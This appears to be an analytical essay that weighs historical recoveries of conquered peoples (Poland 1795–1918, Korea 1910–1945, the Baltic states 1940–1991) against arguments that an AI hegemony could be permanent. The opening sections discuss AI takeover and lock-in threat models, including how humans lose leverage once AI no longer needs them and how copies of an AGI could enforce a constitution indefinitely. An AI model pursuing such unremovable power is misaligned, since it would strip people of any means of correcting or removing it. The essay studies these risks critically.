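# Recovery of conquered peoples and the permanence of AI hegemony

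## Why does the recovery of conquered peoples bear on rule by AI?

Conquest has often destroyed a state without destroying its people. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing up Poland in 1795, and an independent Poland returned in 1918. Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and lost it in 1945. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and all three were independent again in 1991. For decades, each of these nations was a subject people, meaning a people living under a power that it did not choose and could not remove by its own strength. Recovery means the return of such a people to self-rule, whether or not the old state and its borders also return. Korea's recovery, for example, produced two states.

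Writers on the future of AI have begun to consider AI hegemony, a world in which one AI system, or several acting together, holds so much military and economic power that humans cannot remove it. No such hegemony exists today. If one arose, humans would be in the position of a subject people. The three cases offer some hope, because they suggest that a people can lose completely, wait, and return when its ruler falls. The ruler has to weaken eventually and the people have to survive until then, but they never have to defeat the ruler themselves.

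### The argument against the hope

The case against it fits into four lines.

1. These peoples recovered mainly because their conquerors fell or changed.
2. The conquerors fell or changed through decay, succession crises, outside shocks or a change of policy.
3. An AI hegemony could avoid all of these.
4. So the route by which these peoples recovered would be closed.

The historical record can confirm or refute premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is about AI systems that nobody has built, so it rests on arguments about what such systems could do. Line 4 is the conclusion.

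The word "mainly" in premise 1 leaves room for whatever the conquered did on their own behalf. Premise 2 has to be a complete or nearly complete list of the ways a ruler could fall. If an AI ruler could fall in a way that no empire ever did, such as through a flaw shared by every copy, there would again be reason for hope. The "could" in premise 3 does not quite support the "would" in the conclusion, because a hegemony that could avoid collapse might not try to, or might choose to give up power. The stronger conclusion also requires the premise that the hegemony would do what its survival required.

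The most detailed defence of something like premise 3 is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their list of what brought down past governments differs a little from the one in premise 2: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion from within. They don't claim the list is exhaustive, but use it to show that the instability of past states is weak evidence against stable ones in future, since each cause might stop applying.

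The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point with an analogy in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always ends up in one slot. The analogy weakens the simple induction "every empire has fallen, so this one will", because it shows that long turbulence can still end in a permanent state. It does much less to establish premise 3, because whether human society resembles a roulette wheel is what is in dispute.

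### What "cannot remove" and "lock-in" mean

An AI system could be extremely capable and still be easy to remove, if it stopped when people stopped supplying it with electricity. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical work, ties human leverage to how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires humans. Whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere has leverage. The paper recommends that people build devices that commit AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition to more capable and independent systems, because any later bargain would be with a stronger party. Its theorems rest on assumptions that a reader may reject, including that AI grows more independent as it grows more capable, and that conflict becomes less harmful to the AI and more harmful to humans. They still give a usable test for AI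 hegemony, which begins when humans no longer hold anything the AI needs and can no longer stop it by force.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, distinguishes misalignment from misuse, in which a system accurately carries out the harmful purposes of the people who direct it. The two can occur together, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

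Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a lock-in as an event that significantly reduces a notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future, leaving far fewer outcomes with a non-trivial probability. Human extinction counts as a lock-in. So does a case in which many independent groups set off into space in different directions and worldwide coordination becomes permanently impossible.

They considered another definition, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". They objected that one must first settle who is supposed to be able or unable to make the change, which is often hard. Koreans under Japanese rule, for example, could not end it by their own strength, but the government in Tokyo could have decided to end it. Whether that rule was almost impossible to change therefore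 depends on whether one means for the Koreans or for the government in Tokyo.

MacAskill calls the two-part definition the best he knows, but he still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests a state that society cannot escape, perhaps because nobody has a good way out. That leaves out what he considers some of the central cases, in which powerful people shape a society in some way and go on doing so indefinitely because they won't change their minds, although they could. Defining lock-in as a high probability that a society's state will persist doesn't work either, because a loose standard of "the same state" includes too much and a strict one excludes a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. He also gives the example of either the United States or China becoming the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The form of government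 might change a great deal afterwards in either case, but which country became the hegemon could still matter for the whole of the future.

So MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have occurred, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. There is no sharp line between this and lock-in, because the two-part definition of lock-in doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

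The change of term matters for a subject people because many conquerors could let their subjects go, but won't. It also shows how a subject people's concerns differ from MacAskill's. He regards the persistence of values as much more important than the persistence of any particular regime, but a subject people cares a great deal about the regime. The relevant period is also shorter for them. Poland's wait of 123 years was the longest of the three, so a hegemony would not have to last for millions of years to prevent recovery, only long enough to outlast the people's ability to recover.

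### An AI that rules, and people who rule through AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list the danger of AI takeover, in which misaligned AI overpowers humanity, separately from the danger of human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Human takeover would produce an AI-backed human regime, in which a human ruler or group holds power through AI systems loyal to it.

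*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) identifies two groups that could rule through AI agents while keeping control of them. Companies that develop the agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others, as suits the business, and authoritarian governments could use them to stifle dissent. The paper also warns that perfect enforcement could end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, which bears on whether such a regime would ever change its policy under pressure from the people it rules.

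The two kinds of ruler differ for the people they rule. An AI-backed human regime is led by humans, who have families and rivals and may change their minds. It could also rule one nation and leave others free, as past empires did. A misaligned AI hegemony would rule everyone, with no human government in charge that might reconsider its rule and none outside that could help.

A human regime backed by AI can become an AI hegemony. MacAskill describes how a global hegemon could make a constitution permanent. The hegemon would align an AGI to enforce the constitution, then give it power, either by letting it run the country outright or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that the working versions still had the same goal. This arrangement starts as an AI-backed human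 regime, but would become an AI hegemony once no living person could amend the constitution or switch off the system that enforces it. The AI would not be misaligned, because it would be doing what its makers had asked.

Most of the literature on lock-in is about regimes of this sort, which begin with people who know what they want and have AI that will carry it out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explicitly do not discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover. They remark only that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than humans are to carry on as before. MacAskill also treats AI takeover as a separate matter.

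This leaves a gap in premise 3. The case for a stable regime depends on being able to give AI systems a chosen goal and verify that they keep it. A misaligned AI exists only because its makers could not do this. The AI might do better than they did when building its own successor systems, the newer models that take over the work and power of older ones, or it might build none. But the argument assumes a regime whose founders had solved this problem, so it does not automatically extend to a hegemony that arose because nobody had.

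The problem of successors also arises in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will not help it violate other states' sovereignty. A guarantee about one system is worth little if that system may help develop another without it. The paper therefore proposes that each system assist with the next only if the next carries the same guarantee. It concedes that steering AI behaviour reliably is already difficult and would presumably be harder across many generations. This difficulty counts against premise 3, whoever rules. The paper also notes that a method that could fix respect for state sovereignty in place could be misused to fix malicious principles there too.

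### Feasible, likely and permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue about what AGI would make feasible, not what is likely to happen. They claim that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values without loss, and to build institutions of AI systems that competently pursue those values until something external stops them or the values themselves require them to stop. Such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself against outside threats. Roughly human-level AI would be enough. They consider their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption solid, but are less sure about alignment and about goal drift, an unintended change in what an AI system pursues as it learns and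 acts. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long in complete stagnation. They give at least a 20% probability that a stable society lasting a trillion years is feasible, and think it more likely than not if encounters with alien civilisations are excluded.

The 20% is their credence that such a society is possible at all, not that anyone will build one. They allow that almost no humans might want an institution whose goal they could never revise. But they also point out that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that great wealth would make stability inexpensive.

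MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that a global hegemon would arise in the decades after AGI, and fairly likely that people able to control the future would try to do so. He bases these judgements on how commonly rulers have tried to entrench themselves, not on a model. He also argues that a hegemon's rule need not be permanent from the start. A world government secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for 20 more, then use those 20 to gain another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

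Seven such terms add up to 1,270 years. A government with a 95% chance of surviving each term would have about a 70% chance of surviving all seven, and with enough further terms at the same odds it would almost certainly fall. Longer terms are therefore not enough for permanence unless the risk in each term also keeps shrinking, fast enough that the total risk stays small. But the first four or five terms might decide the outcome for a people that can hold out for only a few generations.

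Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentrated power does not in itself establish permanent disempowerment, which they define as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of restoring it. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent has to explain why the available mechanisms of correction fail and why restoration would stay out of reach. Failure to recover by a given date does not show that the loss is permanent. In 1900, for example, more than a century had passed since the last partition of Poland, which regained its independence 18 years later.

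Past recoveries do not guarantee future ones either, and Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about the disasters that humanity has survived so far. But anyone who asserts premise 3 bears the burden they describe, and must account for each item in premise 2: why decay would not set in, why no succession would go wrong, why no outside shock would arrive, and why the ruler would never relent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have at least sketched such an explanation for an AI-backed human regime, but neither they nor MacAskill attempt one for a hegemony of misaligned AI.

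## How did Poland, Korea and the Baltic states regain independence?

The argument's first premise is that these peoples regained independence mainly because their conquerors fell or changed. This is close to the truth for Poland and Korea. Historians still disagree about the Baltic states, because some think the Balts helped break up the state that ruled them.

### Poland, 1795–1918

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, but a single deputy could block its parliament, and its neighbours could usually find one willing to do so. Frederick the Great of Prussia engineered the first partition in 1772 to keep Austria from going to war over Russia's victories against the Ottoman Empire. Prussia, Russia and Austria each took Polish land instead. The Commonwealth lost about 211,000 square kilometres and four and a half million people, and a parliament that the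 three powers had convened for the purpose made the loss legal.

The Poles spent the next two decades on reform. They set up a national education commission and in May 1791 adopted a written constitution that abolished the single-deputy veto. Russia invaded the following year, with the help of Polish nobles who opposed the constitution, and in 1793 Russia and Prussia each took another share. Tadeusz Kościuszko led a failed rising in 1794, and in 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest. Russia ended up with about 62% of the Commonwealth's land. In January 1797 the three powers agreed in a secret article to suppress the name of the Kingdom of Poland forever.

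Napoleon partly restored a Polish state in 1807. He had defeated Prussia the year before, and he created the Duchy of Warsaw out of land that Prussia had taken from Poland, then enlarged it in 1809 at Austria's expense. The Duchy had a constitution and a Polish army, but it depended on Napoleon's victories and did not survive his defeat. Russian troops occupied it in 1813, and two years later the Congress of Vienna turned most of it into a Kingdom of Poland, with the tsar as its king and its own parliament and army. Poland's erasure between 1795 and 1918 was therefore less complete than it looks on a map, since for more than twenty of those 123 years some Poles ran their own institutions under a foreign sovereign.

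The Kingdom's army made the uprising of November 1830 possible. Officer cadets began it in Warsaw, most of the army joined them, and in January 1831 the parliament dethroned Tsar Nicholas I. The Polish and Russian regular armies fought for most of a year. No foreign power helped Poland, and Warsaw fell in September 1831. Nicholas then abolished the constitution, the parliament and the separate army, so the insurgents of January 1863 had no army to start with. They fought in small bands, under a secret government that issued decrees and collected taxes from hiding. Russian troops had crushed nearly all of them by the end of 1864.

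Prussia helped Russia in 1863 by agreeing to cooperate against insurgents along their common border. The partitioning powers often quarrelled, but each held Polish land and none wanted a Polish state next door. While that lasted, Poles who rebelled against one power could not expect the other two to send troops to help them.

After 1864 Russia deported thousands of insurgents to Siberia and made Russian the language of government and schools. Prussia imposed German on its Poles in much the same way. Many Poles gave up on insurrection and put their effort into schools, farms and businesses, a programme they called "organic work". But Austria needed support at home after losing a war to Prussia in 1866, and it gave its Polish province of Galicia wide self-government. Galicia had Polish-speaking officials, and universities in Kraków and Lwów that taught in Polish. Many of the people who staffed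 the new Polish state in 1918 came from Galicia.

When Poland regained independence in 1918, nobody alive could remember the Commonwealth. Human Bridges' *Dead States, Living Borders*, an article by the co-developer of a digital historical atlas, credits the Polish language, Catholicism and literature with keeping the idea of the country alive. Adam Mickiewicz, for example, published the epic *Pan Tadeusz* in 1834 while in exile in Paris. This explanation is plausible, but the article covers only Poland, Armenia and Vietnam, which all recovered, so it cannot show whether nations that never recovered also kept their language, religion and literature.

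In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Russia, the first time in a century that the powers that had partitioned Poland were divided in this way. All three armies conscripted Poles, who ended up fighting each other. But the governments now had a reason to compete for Polish loyalty, and their offers grew more generous as the war went on. Germany and Austria-Hungary overran Russian Poland in 1915 and proclaimed a Kingdom of Poland there in November 1916, hoping to recruit Polish soldiers. The government that replaced the tsar in March 1917 accepted the principle of an independent Poland. In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson made Polish independence one of his Fourteen Points for peace.

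Polish leaders backed opposing sides in the First World War. Józef Piłsudski raised legions that fought beside Austria-Hungary against Russia, but in 1917 he broke with the Germans, who imprisoned him for it. His rival Roman Dmowski worked first with Russia and later with the Western Allies, who recognised his committee in Paris as Poland's representative.

Nobody could have planned that both sides would lose. Revolution took Russia out of the war by March 1918, Austria-Hungary broke up that autumn, and Germany signed an armistice on 11 November. If either side had won outright, Poland would probably have become the winner's client state.

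Piłsudski, just out of prison, reached Warsaw on 10 November. The next day the Regency Council, which the Germans and Austrians had set up, gave him command of its troops, while Poles disarmed German soldiers in the streets. The new state then had to fight for nearly all of its borders. It fought Ukrainians for eastern Galicia and Germans around Poznań, but only Soviet Russia could have destroyed it. The Poles defeated the Red Army near Warsaw in August 1920, and the Treaty of Riga settled the eastern border in March 1921.

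Human Bridges dates Poland's return to 1918 in one passage and to 1921 in another. There is a case for each date. By the end of 1918, the empires that had partitioned Poland had fallen, which gave the Poles an opportunity they could not have created themselves, as they had learned from the uprisings defeated in 1831 and 1864. But they still needed an army and more than two years of war, ending in 1921, to secure their state. Ukrainians used the same opportunity to declare independence, fought for it against several enemies at once, including Poland, and had lost it by 1921.

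### Korea, 1910–1945

Japan took Korea in steps. It defeated Russia, its last serious rival there, in the war of 1904–05, and in November 1905 made Korea a protectorate, giving Japan control of Korean foreign policy. In 1907 it forced Emperor Gojong to abdicate and disbanded the Korean army. Some of the dismissed soldiers joined guerrilla bands in the countryside, and Japanese troops hunted them down over the next few years. Japan annexed the country through a treaty signed on 22 August 1910, which took effect a week later.

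The largest challenge to Japanese rule began on 1 March 1919. Gojong had died in January, amid rumours of poison, and Koreans had heard of Wilson's support for self-determination. Activists in Seoul read out a declaration of independence, and peaceful marches spread across the country over the following weeks. Between 800,000 and two million people took part. Police and soldiers put the movement down by force. Estimates of the dead range from about 800 to about 7,500, and a Korean count from 1920 gives nearly 47,000 arrests. No foreign government officially supported the movement.

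Poles and Koreans appealed to the principle of self-determination in the same months. Poland's rulers had just lost a world war, while Japan, which ruled Korea, had been on the winning side and had a seat at the Paris peace conference, where the victors were deciding which nations would have states. This explains why Poland regained independence then and Korea did not much better than any difference in the two peoples' courage or unity.

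The movement led Japan to relax its rule for a time and allow newspapers in Korean, and it led exiles to form a Provisional Government in Shanghai. But protest inside Korea never again reached the same size. When Sunjong, the last emperor, died in 1926, several hundred people, many of them students, demonstrated on the day of his funeral. They faced at least 7,000 police and soldiers, and about 200 went to jail. Exiles were not safe either. In 1937 the Soviet government deported the Koreans of the Soviet Far East, including those in the Korean quarter of Vladivostok, which had been a centre of the independence movement since 1911.

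Japan invaded China that same year, and the colonial government began trying to turn Koreans into Japanese. It pushed the Korean language out of schools, made people worship at Shinto shrines, and, under an order of November 1939, pressed families to adopt Japanese-style names, which most did. It sent Korean workers to Japanese mines and factories, drafted young men into the army, and forced or tricked many women into brothels for Japanese troops. Of the policies described in this section, this was the most direct attempt to end a people's existence as a people. It lasted less than ten years, so nobody knows what effect it would have had over fifty.

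Japan ruled Korea for 35 years, so "for generations" somewhat overstates how long the country waited. A Korean who was 20 at the annexation was 55 at the liberation and could tell grandchildren what the old state had been like. In Poland, by contrast, nobody alive in 1918 could remember the country as it was before the partitions.

Foreign leaders promised Korea its independence. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Chiang Kai-shek met in Cairo in November 1943, and their communiqué, which the History and Public Policy Program reproduces from American diplomatic papers, stated that "in due course Korea shall become free and independent". *Documents with Commentaries*, from Japan's National Diet Library, dates the communiqué to 1 December and records that the Americans drafted it, the British amended it, and the Allies carried its policy over into the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945.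 Korean exiles had lobbied Chiang and may have influenced the sentence, but none of them took part in the conference. The phrase "in due course" set no date, and Roosevelt had in mind a period of international trusteeship, possibly a long one.

Other countries' forces then defeated Japan. The United States destroyed its fleet, burned its cities and, in August 1945, dropped two atomic bombs. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week, and the emperor announced the surrender on 15 August. Korean units had fought in China and Korean guerrillas in Manchuria, but they were too few to affect the outcome. The Provisional Government's small army was still training with American officers for operations inside Korea when the war ended.

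On the day Japan surrendered, the activist Yŏ Unhyŏng formed a committee to keep order and prepare Korea for self-government. Local committees took over in much of the country, and on 6 September the movement's leaders proclaimed a People's Republic of Korea. The proclamation had little effect, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to divide Korea into two occupation zones at the 38th parallel, a line two American officers had chosen on the night of 10 August. American troops landed on 8 September, refused to recognise either the People's Republic or the Provisional Government as a government, and set up a military government. In the north, the Soviet army worked through the local committees and put communists in charge of them.

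Two Korean states formed in 1948, and in 1950 the North invaded the South. By most estimates the war killed more than two million people. Several groups sought to govern Korea in August 1945, but unlike Poland in 1918, it had no army of its own in the country, and the armies that had beaten Japan could decide what came next.

### The Baltic states, 1940–1991

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania first became modern independent states after the same collapse that freed Poland. They declared independence in 1918, fought for it, and signed peace treaties with Soviet Russia in 1920. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided the region between them in a secret protocol to the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact. The Soviet Union forced the three governments to accept military bases that autumn, occupied the countries in June 1940, staged elections with a single approved list, and annexed all three in the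 first week of August.

In the summer of 1941, German troops drove the Soviet Union out of the Baltic states within weeks. Many Balts hoped to get their states back, but Germany installed its own occupation administration, and over the next three years the Germans and local collaborators murdered most of the region's Jews. The Red Army returned in 1944. The Balts had seen their ruler beaten twice in four years, and both times another great power took its place. Whether a conqueror's defeat frees the people it rules depends a good deal on whether another power is close enough to take over.

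Tens of thousands of men, most of them in Lithuania, fought the returning Soviets from the forests. They were counting on a war between the West and the Soviet Union that never came. Soviet forces had largely destroyed the partisans by the early 1950s, with deportation as one of their main methods. Soviet police had already deported about 15,000 people from Latvia in June 1941, and in March 1949 they removed more than 90,000 from the three Baltic states in a few days, many of them from farms that had fed the partisans.

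Immigration changed the region more slowly. Workers and military families arrived from the rest of the Soviet Union for four decades. In the 1989 census, Estonians made up 61.5% of Estonia's population, down from 88% in 1934, and Latvians made up 52% of Latvia's, down from about 75% before the war. Lithuania had attracted fewer migrants and was still almost 80% Lithuanian. Latvians may have been only a decade or two from becoming a minority in Latvia, but their share rose after independence. Brzechczyn's *On the Process of Liberation of the Baltic Countries* gives a later figure of 59.8%.

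Meanwhile the three Baltic states continued to exist on paper. The United States and most other Western countries never recognised the Soviet annexation, and Washington still treated the old Baltic diplomatic missions as legitimate. Interviewed in Deep Baltic's *The Baltic Role in the Soviet Collapse* (2026), the Latvian historian Una Bergmane accepts that the countries' small size probably helped. Moscow did not care enough to make an issue of the policy, and the Western leaders who kept it up probably did not expect it to have any practical effect. Lawyers at the Bank of France took it more seriously, and refused to hand over Lithuanian and Latvian gold to either the French or the Soviet government in case the two countries regained independence and asked for it. But when the French foreign ministry asked its European counterparts around 1989 whether they had recognised the annexation,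 some replied that they would have to look in their archives.

The Baltic states regained independence although nobody had defeated the Soviet Union in war. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, after three ageing leaders had died in under three years, and set out to reform the system. He relaxed censorship from late 1986 under a policy of *glasnost*, or openness. Until then, secession was a marginal idea even among the Balts, who had come to see Soviet rule as a fact of life, according to the political scientist Mark Beissinger's *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* (2009).

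The first big protests were against a dam on the Daugava river in Latvia and phosphorite mining in Estonia. Mass movements called popular fronts followed in 1988 (Deep Baltic's introduction dates them to 1987), and at first they declared support for Gorbachev's reforms. That November, the Estonian parliament declared that its own laws took precedence over Soviet ones. On 23 August 1989, the fiftieth anniversary of the pact with Germany, people joined hands in a chain from Tallinn through Riga to Vilnius, known as the "Baltic Way". Beissinger puts the number at up to a million, and other counts go as high as two million.

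In early 1990 the fronts and their allies won elections to the republics' parliaments. The Soviet constitution provided for these bodies, which for decades had approved whatever Moscow wanted. Now they could pass laws that their voters regarded as binding. Lithuania declared independence on 11 March, while Estonia and Latvia announced only a transition to it. Bergmane thinks this was mainly because Estonia and Latvia had much larger Russian-speaking populations. She adds that the Lithuanian Communist Party was more united in favour of independence than the Estonian and Latvian parties were.

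Many outsiders thought this reckless. Time's *Soviet Union Cry Independence*, written before those elections, judged that the Baltic economies were too entangled with the Soviet one for the republics to manage on their own. Western leaders feared what would happen to Gorbachev. François Mitterrand told George H. W. Bush that pushing too far would produce a military dictatorship in Moscow, and Helmut Kohl asked the Lithuanian prime minister, Kazimira Prunskienė, to wait until German unification was complete. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told him that the United States did not want to encourage the break-up of the Soviet Union. Moscow imposed a blockade on Lithuania and lifted it that summer, after the Lithuanians agreed to suspend the effects of their declaration.

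In January 1991 Soviet forces attacked in Vilnius and killed several people in Riga. Engelsberg Ideas' *A ship without a captain*, a review of a history of the Soviet collapse, reports that fourteen civilians were killed in Vilnius. Crowds gathered to protect the parliaments, people in Riga built barricades, and Western countries cancelled loans and credits. Gorbachev denied responsibility, and the crackdown went no further. Few Balts expected the respite to last. In May the Estonian foreign minister, Lennart Meri, warned that if they could not settle the question now, "we will not have another chance within the next hundred years".

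Their chance came on 19 August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days. Estonia declared full independence on the 20th and Latvia on the 21st, before the outcome was certain. Other countries quickly recognised all three Baltic states, and the Soviet Union did so on 6 September, about three months before it dissolved. The last Russian troops left Estonia and Latvia on 31 August 1994.

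All three Baltic states maintained that they were restoring their pre-war states, not founding new ones, although many in Estonia's Popular Front had wanted a second republic. Estonia and Latvia then gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the occupation and to their descendants. This excluded hundreds of thousands of people who had settled there under Soviet rule or whose parents had. Bergmane points out that restoring the old states did not in itself require this policy. Estonia and Latvia chose it, and Russian-speakers suffered much of the resulting harm.

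### Did the conquerors simply fall?

Poles and Koreans did very little to bring about the defeats that freed them. There is a serious argument that the Baltic peoples did more to bring about the Soviet collapse, and Beissinger has made it at greatest length. He argues that national movements, at first concentrated in a few republics, turned a reform into a break-up, though he does not claim that nationalism was the only cause of the collapse.

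Part of his evidence is a count of thousands of demonstrations across the Soviet Union. Protests with nationalist but not democratic demands were almost three times as frequent as those with democratic but not nationalist demands, and drew ten times as many participants. The gap between nationalist and economic protest was even larger, although living standards were falling fast. These figures show which causes could mobilize people, but not that the protests broke up the state, since demonstrations in Tallinn did not necessarily change anything in Moscow.

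Beissinger tries to supply that link in the rest of his argument. By June 1988 dissidents from six nations had set up a coordinating committee. The Baltic fronts then helped to start similar movements in other republics, partly out of conviction and partly because Moscow would find many revolts harder to suppress than three. Liber (2003), reviewing the book in which Beissinger first set out this account, also describes the movements spreading from the Baltic republics in the summer and autumn of 1988 to Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Ukraine, and finally to Russia.

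The most important step came in June 1990, when Russia's parliament, under Boris Yeltsin, declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13 (Beissinger 2023, *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*). Balts had popularised the demand for sovereignty two years earlier. After the declaration, the largest nation in the Soviet Union had a government that competed with the Soviet one for power.

Beissinger also argues that the revolts gradually weakened the state's ability to repress them. After soldiers attacked demonstrators in Tbilisi in April 1989, politicians and the public turned against using the army against demonstrators. The same units still had to go from one trouble spot to the next, and their morale fell. Most of the officers who commanded key units during the coup of August 1991 had taken part in such operations, and they refused orders to use force on Russian crowds. Beissinger thinks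 the connection was hardly an accident, which is a reasonable inference from their careers.

Beissinger's comparison between countries is less convincing. Nearly all the communist governments that fell around 1990 were either dominated by Moscow or federations of national republics, while the six that survived (China, Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, North Korea and Cuba) were neither. But none of the six had liberalised its politics as Gorbachev did, and Beissinger calls this the chief reason they survived. With so few cases, the comparison cannot separate the effect of national grievances from the effect of loosening political control.

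Other scholars put the causes in Moscow. Jerry Hough, Steven Solnick and Stephen Kotkin give nationalism only a minor part and put more weight on failing institutions, a declining economy and officials who were enriching themselves. The fullest recent version of this argument is Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021). LSE's *Book Review* (2022) presents economic strain as the book's main explanation, and a Wilson Center summary, also titled *Collapse*, describes how Gorbachev's reforms deprived the government of resources and strengthened separatism. On this view, the national movements were largely a consequence of a collapse that had begun at the centre. Zubok also thinks a more competent leader could have prevented that collapse.

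Beissinger replied in his 2023 review of the book that debt crises and runaway inflation are common. In a standard study of 69 countries, 94% had at least one period of runaway inflation between 1900 and 2011, but fewer than 7% of such crises led even to a coup attempt or a mass revolt, let alone to a country breaking up along national lines. He adds that nobody could have carried out the rescue plans of 1990 without first settling whether Moscow or the republics had the final say. He also objects that almost three-fifths of the book covers 1991, when he thinks it was already too late to save the union.

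The inflation figures show that economic trouble alone does not break up a country. They don't refute Zubok's explanation, though, because he combines the economic crisis with the dismantling of the Communist Party's apparatus, and few of those 69 countries were dismantling the organisation that held them together at the same time. Public opinion is also hard to interpret. In March 1991 about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum wanted to keep a reformed union, although six republics, including the three Baltic ones, refused to hold the vote. In December about 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence. The national movements may explain the change, but so may the August coup, which happened between the two votes.

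History Today's *Could the Soviet Union Have Survived?* collects answers from four historians. One of them, Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador in Moscow when the Soviet Union collapsed, remarked that people still argue about the fall of Rome and will not soon agree about the Soviet collapse.

The dispute matters less for the first premise, however, because Beissinger himself calls *glasnost* the critical condition for the collapse, without which the movements could not have acted. He thinks repression could easily have stopped them in 1988 or early 1989, and he has little doubt that the Balts would have been crushed if they had been alone. So even on the account most favourable to the movements, their success depended on a ruler who had relaxed political control and was reluctant to kill on a large scale, and on other nations rebelling at the same time. The partisans of the 1940s,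 who came from the same peoples and had weapons, fought Stalin and lost.

Gorbachev wanted a reformed union that the Baltic states would be content to stay in, and he resisted their independence with a blockade and, at least for a time, with troops. But his change of policy gave them room to act, and they used it to gain the independence he had been trying to prevent. Igor Grazin, an Estonian member of the Soviet parliament, wrote in *On the Influence of Baltic Policy on the Process of Democratization* (1991) that large changes usually need large forces, but that a small push can have a considerable effect where things are in an unstable balance. The three Baltic republics could supply such a push even with well under 3% of the Soviet population.

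They could not have known when the balance would become unstable. Beissinger observes in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* that if anyone had surveyed Western experts in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up, nearly all would have called the break-up highly unlikely or impossible.

The table compares the three cases. Its last column lists what each people suffered under foreign rule and in regaining independence.

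| | Years held | What ended the rule | What the people had ready | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 123 (1795–1918), with partial self-government for some of them | Defeat or revolution in all three ruling empires in 1917–18 | Wartime legions, rival leaders with friends on both sides, trained officials from Galicia, a living language and literature | Two crushed risings, deportations to Siberia, Poles conscripted against each other, wars over the borders until 1921 |
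| Korea | 35 (1910–1945) | Japan's defeat by the Allies | A government in exile that no great power recognised, small forces abroad, local committees formed within weeks | Killings and mass arrests in 1919, forced assimilation and labour, division, and the war of 1950–53 |
| Baltic states | 51 (1940–1991), three of them under Germany | Gorbachev's reforms, revolts across the Soviet Union, and the failed coup of August 1991 | Elected parliaments, mass movements, a legal claim that most Western states had kept alive | Deportations, a lost partisan war, lasting population change, deaths in January 1991, and many residents left without citizenship |

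## How often have conquerors fallen in time for the conquered to recover?

People cite Poland, Korea and the Baltic states because they recovered. Cases picked for that reason can show how recovery happens, but not how often. Estimating that frequency requires listing conquests without regard to their outcome, then counting how many of the conquered peoples recovered.

### States that disappeared after 1816

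*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) was the first systematic study of how often states die and why. Fazal defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state, which can happen through conquest, long occupation or merger. Knowt's anonymous study notes on the article give her count as 50 deaths among 202 states since 1816, 35 of them violent. Study notes are a weak source, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

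In her later book, *State Death*, Fazal (2008) gives a much higher share, noting that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. The article's figure of a quarter has a different denominator, 202 states that include all those founded after 1816. Many of these were founded after 1945, when violent state death had almost stopped, while the countries on the 1816 map faced the whole period when it was more common. Fazal also revised the underlying list of states for the book.

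Neither figure is a count of subject peoples. Tuscany voted in 1860 to join the Kingdom of Sardinia, which became the Kingdom of Italy the next year, and Japan annexed Korea in 1910. Both Tuscany and Korea count as state deaths under this definition, but most Tuscans did not hope to regain their independence in the decades that followed.

A single rate of restoration would also be of little use, because the states that returned were mostly victims of short conquests. According to Knowt, the article treats a state that returns as a separate case, so that hindsight does not affect what counts as a death. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union overran more than a dozen states between 1936 and 1941. Nearly all of these had their own governments again by 1950, although the Soviet Union dominated several of them, and the Baltic states were the main exceptions. By contrast, almost none of the states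 that became part of a united Germany or Italy came back. An average of the two groups would describe neither, and it would be a poor guide to what happens when a conqueror stays undefeated for a century.

Fazal also found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. Eighteenth-century Poland is a standard example. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) adds that involvement in a territorial dispute is a reliable predictor of state death. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival.

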